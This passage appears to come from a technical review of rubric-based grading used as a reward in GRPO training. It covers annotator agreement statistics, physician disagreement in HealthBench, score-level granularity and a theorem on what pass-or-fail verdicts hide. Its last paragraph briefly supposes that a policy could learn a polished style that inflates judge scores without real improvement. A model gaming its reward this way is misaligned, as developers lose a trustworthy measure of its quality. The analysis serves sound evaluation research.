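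The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers and how much from the raters. It has several forms, and the form matters a great deal. ICC(2,1) describes the score of one rater, while ICC(3,k) describes the average of *k* raters and ignores constant differences in strictness. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) calculated several measures from the same human ratings of students' answers to economics tasks, with two to four raters per answer:

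| Criterion | All raters agree | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC(3,k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (yes or no) | 96.3% | 0.680 | 0.945 |
| Argumentation (yes or no) | 46.8% | 0.173 | 0.661 |
| Coherence (0 to 3) | 16.5% | 0.302 | 0.849 |
| Sum score | – | 0.653 | 0.897 |

For coherence, an author could quote the ICC of 0.849 and report "good reliability", or quote the alpha of 0.302 and report "poor agreement". The ICC is higher partly because it describes the average of four ratings. If each rating has a reliability of 0.302, the standard formula gives their average a reliability of 4 × 0.302/(1 + 3 × 0.302) = 0.63. The rest of the gap probably comes from some raters being consistently stricter than others, which lowers alpha but not this form of the ICC. It is reasonable to ignore differences in strictness for a GRPO reward as long as one judge scores the whole group, because subtracting the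 group's average removes any constant harshness. But if training will use a single verdict, it isn't reasonable to ignore the difference between one rater and an average of four.

The sum score has a much higher alpha than either argumentation or coherence. Errors on separate criteria partly cancel in a total, so the total can be fairly reliable even when many of the individual verdicts are not. Exact agreement on a whole checklist becomes less likely as the checklist gets longer. If two annotators agree on 92% of verdicts and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical verdicts on all three blood-thinner criteria 78% of the time, but on all 17 items of a longer rubric only 24% of the time.

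*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as the customary minimum for kappa and adds that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. The imbalance example shows that a fixed threshold can mean little, since the same eight disagreements produce a kappa far below both thresholds in one column and above both in the other.

### Physicians and HealthBench

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, whose developers had physicians check answers against criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, which consist of 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

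Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa a little under 0.4. The data cover only 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, so they don't measure how well physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria that each belong to a single conversation. Those criteria might be easier to apply because they are more specific.

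HealthBench's developers used the same verdicts to test GPT-4.1 as a grader. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it reached a macro F1 of 0.709, while the physicians' macro F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreement caps the score any grader could reach, because a grader cannot match both sides when physicians disagree.

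They also broke down the variation in verdicts by source. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of it and differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter than the rest. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise in how particular physicians judge particular cases. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes differences between answers that all the physicians recognise.

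By a rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 61% of the variance in physicians' yes-or-no verdicts. Physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, and disagreement contributes half its frequency to the variance, which gives 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. The other 39% reflects agreement, but 16 percentage points of that is agreement that some criteria are easier to meet than others. This is of no use in GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt on the same criteria. At most 23% of the variance reflects the agreement needed for training, which is agreement on which answers meet a given criterion.

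### Professional rubrics

Two benchmarks with rubrics written by professionals report much higher agreement than HealthBench, though they differ widely from each other. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance with 19,356 criteria. Two experts then marked which criteria two models' answers met on 101 of the tasks. Their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.813. The two figures were probably averaged differently, since a kappa of 0.589 allows a macro F1 of at most 0.795.

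*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring a report of several pages. Two more annotators with the same expertise repeated the verdicts on 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912. The difference in agreement between the two studies may come from their criteria. One *ProfBench* criterion requires a pH of "9.05±0.05", and two chemists are unlikely to disagree about whether a report states it. Criteria about the quality of a legal argument leave more room for disagreement. But the studies also differ in their review procedures and in the answers they sampled, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

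Other studies support the same conclusion. *BLUEX v2* (2026) had two reviewers apply yes-or-no criteria to answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, whose official questions limit what can count as right. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate people's conflict resolution and project management in conversations. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained experts rated whether a model's emotional support soothes users, helps them reframe their situation or endorses their view of it. *RAVEL* (2026) hired 36 people with training in writing to score texts by language models, and each text received two scores.

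| Study | Material | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Professional reports | Fleiss' kappa | 0.912 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Exam answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.820 |
| *RAVEL* | Writing | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial advice | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Conversations | Cohen's kappa | 0.45 to 0.64 |
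| *What Users Cannot See* | Emotional support | Weighted kappa | 0.80 (soothe), 0.69 (reframe), 0.40 (endorse) |

Agreement tends to be high when annotators check a fact and lower when they assess behaviour, although the writing scores don't fit this pattern very well. The differences between neighbouring rows mean little, because the measures and samples vary. The experts in *What Users Cannot See* scored few of the same answers, and the 95% interval for "endorse" runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so agreement could be anywhere from almost none to substantial.

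Agreement can vary unexpectedly between criteria in the same rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used a language model to write 100 chatbot conversations and label them on six criteria. A second annotation pass, done without access to the first labels, covered 50 of the conversations. Kappa was 0.870 for naturalness, 0.781 for satisfaction, 0.777 for helpfulness, 0.622 for factual accuracy, 0.565 for specificity and 0.506 for length.

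Surprisingly, the two labeling passes agreed better on whether a text sounds natural than on whether it is true or too long. Part of the explanation is statistical. Naturalness has four ordered levels, so its agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Accuracy and length had an unweighted kappa. Imbalance also lowers the kappa for length, since two-thirds of the answers in the full dataset are labeled "just right". But some of the disagreement on accuracy was real, and typically arose when one pass treated an omission as a factual error and the other did not. Rao and Callison-Burch call the exercise an audit of how stable the labels are. Because a model wrote the first set of labels, the exercise is weak evidence of how well two people would agree.

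### Why annotators disagree, and what helps

Ambiguous wording is the cause of disagreement that a rubric's author can do most about. In the blood-thinner example, "emergency medical assessment" could include a phone call to the doctor, which a more specific criterion would rule out: "The answer tells the family to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now, whatever his symptoms." Such ambiguity is common in first drafts. The reviewers for *ProfBench* marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues measured agreement only after the revisions, so nobody knows how much the revisions contributed to the high agreement they found.

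*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) tests a more systematic way to find the items that need rewriting. Language models and a human annotator answer each question of a checklist for appraising published studies, and the researchers revise the questions on which the models and the annotator disagree. They then measure agreement again in several subject areas, including some not used in the revision, because the new wording might suit only the documents that prompted it.

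The best evidence that a checklist itself helps people agree is from medicine. Annotators following the protocol in *Consultation Checklists* (2022) evaluate an automatically written medical note by marking each checklist item as present or absent and as correct or incorrect. When the researchers converted these marks to error counts, agreement was much higher than in an earlier study whose annotators only counted errors. The earlier study used other data and a different number of annotators, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

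Annotators sometimes disagree because the prompt is unclear, even when the criterion is well worded. Physicians had sorted a set of HealthBench prompts by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The message about the father leaves out whether he is awake and how hard he hit his head. An annotator who pictures a light bump on a cupboard door may accept advice that someone picturing a fall down the stairs would reject. The author can add the missing facts to the prompt or state in the criterion what annotators should assume.

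These repairs have limits. The uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and differences between criteria explained 4% to 7%, so even a perfect rewrite of HealthBench's worst criteria would leave most of the disagreement. But the 34 consensus criteria are probably better worded than most, and rewriting might reduce disagreement much more in a rough draft of a rubric. Longer instructions don't always help either. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which compared GPT-4o with clinical experts, advises detailed instructions for judging correctness but finds brief ones more suitable for judging relevance.

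Lack of expertise should also cause disagreement, and benchmark developers try to ensure that their annotators are qualified. Akyürek and colleagues required a law degree or, for finance, a master's degree, a financial analyst's charter or at least six years of experience. Wang and colleagues tested annotators on both their field and their understanding of the task. For *Xpertbench* (2026), senior annotators reviewed each expert's trial work and sent back or rejected whatever fell short. None of the three papers compares agreement with and without these measures. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench did not agree more when judging cases in their apparent specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, and they warn that this test could easily miss a real effect.

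Annotators need less expertise when the criterion contains the knowledge needed. An annotator who knows no chemistry can check whether a report gives a pH between 9.00 and 9.10. Gunjal and colleagues asked for criteria of this kind when they had a model write rubrics. But annotators will then not notice a wrong number in the criterion, and they will agree perfectly on mistaken verdicts.

Carelessness and fatigue show up when the same person judges the same thing twice. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) therefore gave each annotator five questions twice and measured how far the answers matched, before comparing the annotators with one another. Without such repeats, which HealthBench lacks, a researcher can't tell whether two annotators hold different views or are each inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists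 who re-examined a borderline breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Such inconsistency need not come from carelessness, and it may account for much of what looks like disagreement between experts.

To discourage careless work, Wang and colleagues asked for a brief justification of every verdict, and *Xpertbench* excluded experts whose quality was inconsistent. Exclusion made little difference in HealthBench. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Exclusion can work only where a few bad annotators cause much of the disagreement, which was not the case there.

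Calibration rounds address several causes of disagreement at once. Annotators score the same sample separately, compare their verdicts, discuss the differences and settle how to read the rubric. Worked examples also show annotators how to read it, ideally with one answer that only just meets a criterion and another that narrowly fails it. After several rounds of calibration, the experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* reached agreement of only 0.45 to 0.64. Without a figure from before calibration, we can't tell how much the rounds helped.

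Calibration also has a drawback for rubrics that will serve as rewards. If the annotators decide in discussion that a phone call to a doctor counts as emergency assessment, their agreement rises, but the judge sees only the written criterion, so they also have to add the decision to the text.

Where verdicts still differ, annotators can settle on a single label by discussion or by adding another annotator's vote. If three annotators each have an independent 90% chance of giving the right verdict, the majority will be right 97% of the time. A majority vote corrects one annotator's slip, but not a misreading that all three share. It also can't help in most of HealthBench, where there are only two graders and every disagreement is a tie. Adjudicating or averaging labels also changes what later comparisons mean. *What Users Cannot See* warns that a judge can agree better with the experts' average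 than the experts agree with each other, simply because averaging removes their individual quirks.

### When both annotators are right

Careful experts who read a clear criterion in the same way still sometimes disagree. Whether a supportive reply endorses a person's view or merely acknowledges it is partly a matter of judgement, which would explain the low kappa for "endorse". Surprisingly, in HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on prompts whose only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity (13.4% of cases) as on prompts without any uncertainty (13.2%). This may be because the criteria for ambiguous prompts are often about whether the answer admits the uncertainty, and two physicians can agree on that while favouring different treatments. Consistent with this, disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, for the group of criteria about hedging.

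Forcing a consensus when annotators' judgements really differ discards information. *RAVEL* averages the two scores for each text to preserve the diversity of judgements, but averaging hides it, because a text scored 2 and 8 gets the same 5 as a text that both annotators scored 5. *RAVEL* then had the five experts who agreed most with the others recheck all the labels, which makes minority views even less likely to remain in the labels.

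LLM-Rubric, which Hashemi and colleagues introduced in 2024, preserves disagreement between annotators. It uses a language model's ratings on several dimensions to predict each annotator's judgements, without treating differences in their standards as errors. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that ratings on several dimensions can reliably approximate human judgement. But a reward is a single number, so a developer who trains on these predictions still has to decide whose standards count. A simple compromise would be to replace the yes-or-no verdict with the share of annotators who say "met". If two out of three annotators pass an answer on a criterion of weight 3, it earns 2 points. The policy then gains less when annotators disagree about whether a criterion is met than when they all say it is. This seems right, although the policy may also learn to avoid anything controversial.

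### Agreement on what the rubric should contain

All of these figures describe how people apply an existing rubric. Their agreement on what the rubric should contain can be different. In *PRBench*, an independent expert marked each finished criterion as valid or not and accepted 93.9% of them, while the experts' kappa for applying the criteria was only 0.589. Lawyers can agree, for example, that an answer should explain the main risk to the client but disagree about whether a given answer does so.

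The 93.9% is also easier to reach than it appears. It is not corrected for chance, and a reviewer who accepts everything would score 100%. More importantly, the reviewer judges only the criteria already written and is not asked to identify missing ones. A harder test would compare rubrics that two experts wrote independently for the same prompt. Shankar and colleagues observed practitioners changing their own criteria within 40 minutes, so two experts are unlikely to write the same list.

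Experts may also agree on every criterion and every verdict but disagree on the weights. In the blood-thinner rubric, an answer that added the explanation of the bleeding risk to the emergency assessment earned 5/6, and one that added the warning signs instead earned 4/6. Another doctor might reasonably think the family needs the warning signs more than the explanation and swap the two weights, which would reverse the scores. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO would then reinforce the one it previously discouraged.

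To make weights more consistent, Akyürek and colleagues had their experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. They report no agreement figure for these weights. In *Consultation Checklists*, annotators label each item irrelevant, non-critical or critical, and the researchers calculate alpha for these importance labels separately from the verdicts.

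## Do fewer score levels make ratings more reliable?

When annotators disagree, many of their ratings are only one level apart. For *SurveyReview* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess survey papers, pairs of annotators independently rated 280 items. They disagreed on 70, by one level in 48 cases and by two levels in 22. Discretisation, which reduces a fine score to a few levels, seems an easy way to remove such disagreements. Chen and colleagues recommend yes-or-no checks because a rater then has to decide only whether an answer meets a criterion, not how far it does.

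But "fewer levels" can mean three different changes, and a higher agreement figure means something different after each of them.

Replacing a 1-to-5 scale with a choice between "met" and "not met" changes the decision raters make, so a developer has to collect new ratings to find out how reliable they are.

A developer can also keep the old ratings and merge levels afterwards, for example by counting 4 and 5 as a pass and everything else as a fail. Merging doesn't change any rater's opinion of the answers, but exact agreement can only rise or stay the same. Two raters who gave the same score still agree after the merge, and some who gave different scores now agree as well.

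A developer can split one graded question into several yes-or-no questions. "How good is the safety advice, from 1 to 5?" might become four questions: whether the answer sends the father to hospital now, warns against aspirin, tells the family to name the blood thinner to the staff, and lists warning signs. The total still has five levels, from 0 to 4, but each question is more specific. Asking four questions also helps in itself, because their errors partly cancel in the total.

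To test whether people judge more consistently when they have fewer options, researchers need to collect new ratings on a shorter scale and compare them with the old ratings after merging the old scores into yes or no. If the new yes-or-no ratings agree with each other no better than the merged ones do, the shorter scale has not made raters more consistent.

### Ten answers and four pass marks

Suppose that two annotators rate ten answers from 1 to 5:

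| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Annotator B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

They give the same score to five answers and are one point apart on the other five. Merging the scores at each possible pass mark has these effects:

| Scoring | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
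|---|---|---|
| All five levels | 50% | 0.37 |
| Pass mark 2 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Pass mark 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pass mark 4 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Pass mark 5 | 80% | 0.38 |

Quadratically weighted kappa, which treats a one-point gap as a small disagreement, is 0.86 for the five-level scores. The pass/fail kappa of 0.60 is lower than this but higher than the unweighted five-level kappa of 0.37, so a developer could use the same twenty ratings to argue for either the full scale or a pass mark.

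The choice of pass mark matters just as much. A pass mark of 3 gives perfect agreement because no pair happens to have one score below 3 and the other at 3 or above. A pass mark of 4 leaves two disagreements because two pairs have one score below 4 and the other at 4 or above. With ten other answers, a different pass mark might well give the most agreement.

Merging score levels can also lower kappa. Suppose two annotators score ten answers. They both give four answers a 1 and four others a 2. They disagree on the last two, with each annotator giving a 3 to the answer that the other gives a 2. Kappa is 0.66. If only a 3 counts as a pass, exact agreement stays at 80%, but kappa falls to −0.11, because merging 1s and 2s removes a distinction the annotators mostly agreed on, and they never agree on a pass.

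When scores are used as a reward, the size of each disagreement matters too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five-level scores of A and B differ by 0.125 on average. With a pass mark of 4, they differ by 0.2, because each of the two remaining disagreements counts as a full point. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, and pass-or-fail scores are more spread out, so comparing the disagreement with the spread is fairer. Weighted kappa does roughly that, and it shows that agreement is still better on the full scale, at 0.86 against 0.60.

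A coarse score can also remove the reward differences that GRPO learns from. If four sampled answers deserve 3, 4, 5 and 5, a pass mark of 3 gives them all the same reward.

### Studies that favour fewer levels

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures that seem to support two levels most clearly. Its benchmark has 101 prompts for systems that search the web and write long reports, with 2,593 criteria written by people. Nine annotators and three judge models assessed 303 reports from three such systems, rating each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For the two-level results, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

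| Agreement between judges and annotators | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Macro F1 of random verdicts at matching rates | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Share of the distance from chance to perfect | 43% to 52% | 29% to 35% |

When Sharma and colleagues merged existing verdicts into two levels, macro F1 rose by 16 to 22 points, depending on the judge and the system. The score for random verdicts rose by 17 points, so most of the gain comes from the statistic. Two levels still score higher after allowing for chance (last row of the table), but by less than in the raw scores. The paper's conclusion that partial credit adds ambiguity "without improving discriminative power" is too strong, because merging existing verdicts can't show that anyone judges better with two options.

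The evidence for the claim about discriminative power is also thin. The three systems rank in the same order on three levels, with average scores of 67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6%, as on two, with 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. However, averages over 101 prompts can hide a lot of lost detail. A partial verdict earns half a criterion's weight, so the drops of 6 to 8 points imply that roughly 12% to 16% of the available weight received partial verdicts. A difference of that size between two answers to the same prompt could easily decide which one GRPO favours.

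Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model grade school students' short science answers with two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. These figures imply that chance agreement fell from about 51% to 35%, which explains much of the fall in accuracy but not all of it, because kappa corrects for chance and also fell. The model's grades were also less consistent across ten runs with five labels than with two. At the strictest threshold for agreement among the runs, it graded 85.6% of the answers with two labels but only 54% with five.

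The five labels, however, are categories rather than steps on a scale: "correct", "partially correct", "contradictory", "irrelevant" and "non-domain". To choose among them, the model has to work out what kind of mistake the student made, which is harder than deciding how good the answer is. The study is therefore weak evidence about a choice between, say, a pass mark and a scale from 1 to 5. It does show that extra categories can make grading less reliable, so a developer who only needs to know whether an answer is right is better off not asking the model to classify the mistake.

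Chen and colleagues report that Mallinar and colleagues (2026) split health rubrics with several Likert-rated dimensions into precise yes-or-no criteria and kept only the most relevant ones for each query. Agreement between raters improved significantly. Because the number, wording and relevance of the questions changed along with the number of score levels, the improvement can't be credited to the yes-or-no format alone.

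### How much is arithmetic, and how much is the question?

The best estimate of the arithmetic part comes from Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*. They asked 25 judge models the same question in two different wordings and measured how much agreement the rewording cost, beyond the judges' ordinary variation when they saw the same wording twice. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording cost 18.1 percentage points on average. When they decided whether a statement was true, it cost 5.7 points. (Both averages leave out judges that were too inconsistent on the identical wording.)

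Rating coherence therefore looked about three times as unstable as checking facts. Bellibatlu and colleagues then merged the coherence ratings, counting 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, and the loss shrank to 7.4 points. Averaged over the judges, merging removed 58.6% of the effect. The remaining loss is still about 1.3 times the loss for factual questions, so most of the extra instability came from the number of score levels and a smaller part from the task itself. They note that a different cutoff would have removed a different share.

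Most of the changes were also small. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 84.8% of the summaries, and its weighted kappa was 0.941. Merging ratings of 4 and 5 makes such a judge look more consistent because changes from 4 to 5 no longer count, but changes from 3 to 4 still do.

How criteria are written affects agreement even when the number of levels stays the same. Sharma and colleagues found that, with two levels, including a few short examples of what would count raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, still with two levels, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, barely above the 0.50 expected from random verdicts. That drop is about as large as the one from moving from two levels to three.

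Human ratings of students' answers show a similar pattern. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, raters applying almost all the medical criteria checked whether the student named a particular diagnosis, test, symptom or treatment, while raters in economics had to judge matters such as whether an argument was coherent. Krippendorff's alpha was at least tentatively acceptable for 32 of the 72 medical criteria and 5 of the 31 economics criteria. Most of the economics criteria are yes-or-no questions too, so the format can't explain the difference. The two subjects had different raters, which may also have contributed.

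### Studies that favour finer scales

The same essay data contain the clearest warning against relying on the yes-or-no format. One economics task asked students for arguments for and against nudging people to save energy. The alpha of 0.173 for argumentation belongs to this task, and another yes-or-no criterion, whether the answer reaches a clear conclusion, did even worse:

| Criterion | Levels | All raters agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
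|---|---|---|---|
| Clear conclusion | 2 | 29.4% | 0.035 |
| Coherent economic argumentation | 2 | 46.8% | 0.173 |
| Coherence | 4 | 16.5% | 0.302 |
| Number of arguments | 5 | 17.4% | 0.311 |

The two yes-or-no criteria do better on unanimous agreement, and the two graded ones do better on alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement. As with the ten answers above, which format looks more reliable depends on the statistic. But a criterion with an alpha of 0.035 is unreliable whichever statistic is used, because its raters agree hardly more than they would by chance.

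*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* suggests that the raters may have set different thresholds for acceptable argumentation. A standard model of rating, a version of which appears in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), explains how this can happen. In that version, a judge forms a continuous impression of an answer and gives it a score of *k* or higher if the impression clears the *k*-th cut point. With two levels, there is only one cut point, but two raters can place it differently. They will then disagree on every answer that falls between their cut points, even if their impressions are the same.

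Experts often differ in strictness. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found large differences between evaluators' average scores, especially for market size and the need for a product. On a graded scale, a developer can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from their scores. Yes-or-no verdicts don't allow a similar correction, because they don't show which answers only just passed.

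The same work also measures how well the experts agree on fine scores and on coarse judgements, but it uses different statistics for each. For the scores, it uses alpha. For the coarse judgements, it takes the ideas that each expert scored above their own median, then divides the number that two experts have in common by the number that at least one of them chose. Two experts who each chose half the ideas at random would have an expected overlap of about 0.33, while random scores would have an alpha of about 0, so a higher coarse figure is not evidence that coarse judgements are more reliable.

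Older research on questionnaires is also evidence against very short scales. Preston and Colman (2000) asked people to rate shops and restaurants on scales of different lengths, and the scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on reliability and validity. This finding applies better to criteria such as clarity or empathy than to factual checks such as whether an answer mentions aspirin, because clarity and empathy, like customer satisfaction, are matters of degree.

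For language models, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They compared the students' average with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation:

| Scale | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

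This result is weak evidence about the number of levels, though results like it are often behind advice to use a short scale. The raters could use fractions on all three scales, so someone scoring from 0 to 5 could still give a 3.7. The study tests the range of the numbers and has no two-level condition. Agreement also didn't fall steadily as the range grew, since 0 to 100 did better than 0 to 10. The best scale was 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are, but 0 to 10 for open-ended chat answers.

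Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the number of score levels in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of more than 1,000 sentences, either on a seven-point scale (1 to 7 or −3 to 3) or on a scale with about a hundred steps (0 to 1 with two decimals, or 0 to 100). After conversion to the 1-to-7 range, ratings from the finer scales differed from the average human rating by 0.44 points on average, compared with 0.55 for the seven-point scales.

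Finer scales have an arithmetic advantage here because the human averages come from 10 or 15 people and are seldom whole numbers. A judge that has to answer in whole numbers will miss them by about a quarter of a point even if its opinion is exactly right. The labels also affect the ratings. Judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on the scale from −3 to 3, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

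Overall, the evidence doesn't favour any particular number of levels. Yes-or-no verdicts work well for checking specific facts. For qualities that come in degrees, raters often disagree about where the cutoff should be instead of which score to give, and this disagreement is harder to see.

### What a single cutoff hides

The studies so far examine whether raters agree. Using ratings as a reward raises another problem, because training changes the answers, and a pass-or-fail verdict may stay the same when they change. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) works out which changes can never affect a set of yes-or-no verdicts.

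Cole assumes that behind every verdict lies a continuous score that the judge doesn't report. For answer *i* and criterion *j*,

$$S_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad Y_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_{ij} > \tau_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here θ is a general factor that all the criteria share, such as the judge's impression of overall quality. λ measures how strongly a criterion's score depends on θ, and ε is the part of the score specific to this answer and criterion. The verdict *Y* is a pass if the hidden score *S* exceeds the cutoff τ.

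Now suppose that every hidden score on one criterion moves away from the cutoff or towards it in the same proportion:

$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau), \qquad d > 0$$

Every score stays on the same side of the cutoff, so no verdict changes. In the following example the cutoff is 70 and every score moves halfway towards it (*d* = 0.5). The last column adds a second cutoff at 40, which creates a middle grade.

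| Score before | Score after | With one cutoff (70) | With two cutoffs (40 and 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | Fail, then fail | Not met, then partly met |
| 50 | 60 | Fail, then fail | Partly met both times |
| 60 | 65 | Fail, then fail | Partly met both times |
| 80 | 75 | Pass, then pass | Met both times |
| 90 | 80 | Pass, then pass | Met both times |

The best answers have become worse and the worst have become better, but the pass-or-fail reward is the same. When *d* is greater than 1, bad answers get worse without lowering the reward. For example, an answer that tells the family to phone the doctor tomorrow and one that tells them to let the father sleep it off both fail the criterion on emergency assessment, so a policy that moves from the first to the second gets the same reward. Comparing the verdicts on different criteria doesn't reveal the change, because none of the verdicts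 has changed.

The middle grade reveals the change in the first row of the table. Cole proves that, if the hidden scores follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution both before and after the change, a second cutoff always reveals such a stretch, given enough answers. The reason is that the pass rate on a criterion depends only on how far the cutoff lies from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

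$$\frac{\tau - \mu}{\sigma}$$

With a cutoff of 70 and a pass rate of 84%, this value is −1. Scores with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 would give this value, and so would scores with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20. A second cutoff at 60 distinguishes the two cases, because about 2.3% of answers fall below 60 in the first and about 6.7% in the second. Two cutoffs give two equations, which are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

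In full, the theorem covers all the criteria together. Two Gaussian distributions of hidden scores, with means μ and μ′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, produce the same pass-or-fail verdicts exactly when

$$\mu' - \tau = D(\mu - \tau), \qquad \Sigma' = D\Sigma D$$

where *D* is a diagonal matrix with one positive stretch factor for each criterion. Any criterion with three or more grades must have a factor of 1, so it can't be stretched without changing the verdicts. A single yes-or-no criterion in an otherwise graded rubric brings back one possible stretch, on that criterion. A fourth or fifth grade removes no further stretch.

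This result depends on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the scores follow a bell curve. Otherwise, all the scores between 40 and 70 could fall towards 40 without changing any grade. The second is that the cutoffs stay fixed. If the judge becomes stricter about what counts as "partly met", a shift in the grades no longer shows that the answers have changed.

### The fourteen tests and HealthBench

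To test the theorem on real data, Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems (MATH) and university science problems (SciBench). A larger Qwen model judged each answer, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria. Cole estimated the cutoffs and other parameters of the theorem's model from 8,192 early answers in each domain. He then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5 in each domain, for a total of fourteen tests.

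With pass-or-fail verdicts, the distributions before and after each stretch were identical, as they had to be, so this result only checks the calculation. With three grades, all fourteen stretches changed the distribution. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes, ranged from 0.023 to 0.115. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would have detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time. This is a best case because the test used the exact distributions, which someone monitoring a real training run would have to estimate. Cole also applied the stretch directly to the judge's scores, without the fitted distribution, and it was again detectable with three grades.

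The tests show that a third grade can expose this kind of change, but because all fourteen stretches were artificial, they don't show that policies produce it in training. The cutoffs also drifted, by about eight times as much as sampling noise could explain on MATH and more than five times as much on SciBench.

Cole describes ordinary improvement as a change in the mean and spread of the general factor θ, so that all the criteria move together. On MATH and SciBench, this description predicted the later verdicts much better than assuming no change, although the fit was far from exact. On HealthBench it did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 compared with 0.106 for the share of answers in each grade. Cole suspects that clinical tasks are so varied that the policy improves on particular criteria and not on a general factor. For example, a policy may well learn to recommend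 emergency care without getting better at explaining the risk of bleeding.

The basic point about stretching still holds, because it is true of any distribution. But given this failure, a developer can't use Cole's model to decide whether a change in medical verdicts is an ordinary improvement. This is a serious limit, since medicine is one of the main fields where researchers train on rubrics.

### What no number of levels can reveal

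Two kinds of change stay hidden however many grades the judge uses. The first is any change within a grade. A finer scale has narrower grades, so it exposes some of these changes, but others stay hidden on any scale with a limited number of levels.

The second stays hidden even if the judge reports its exact score. Suppose a policy learns a confident, polished style that raises the score on each criterion in proportion to λ, the strength of that criterion's link with the general factor. A real improvement in the general factor would raise the scores in the same way, so no statistic based on the scores can separate the two.

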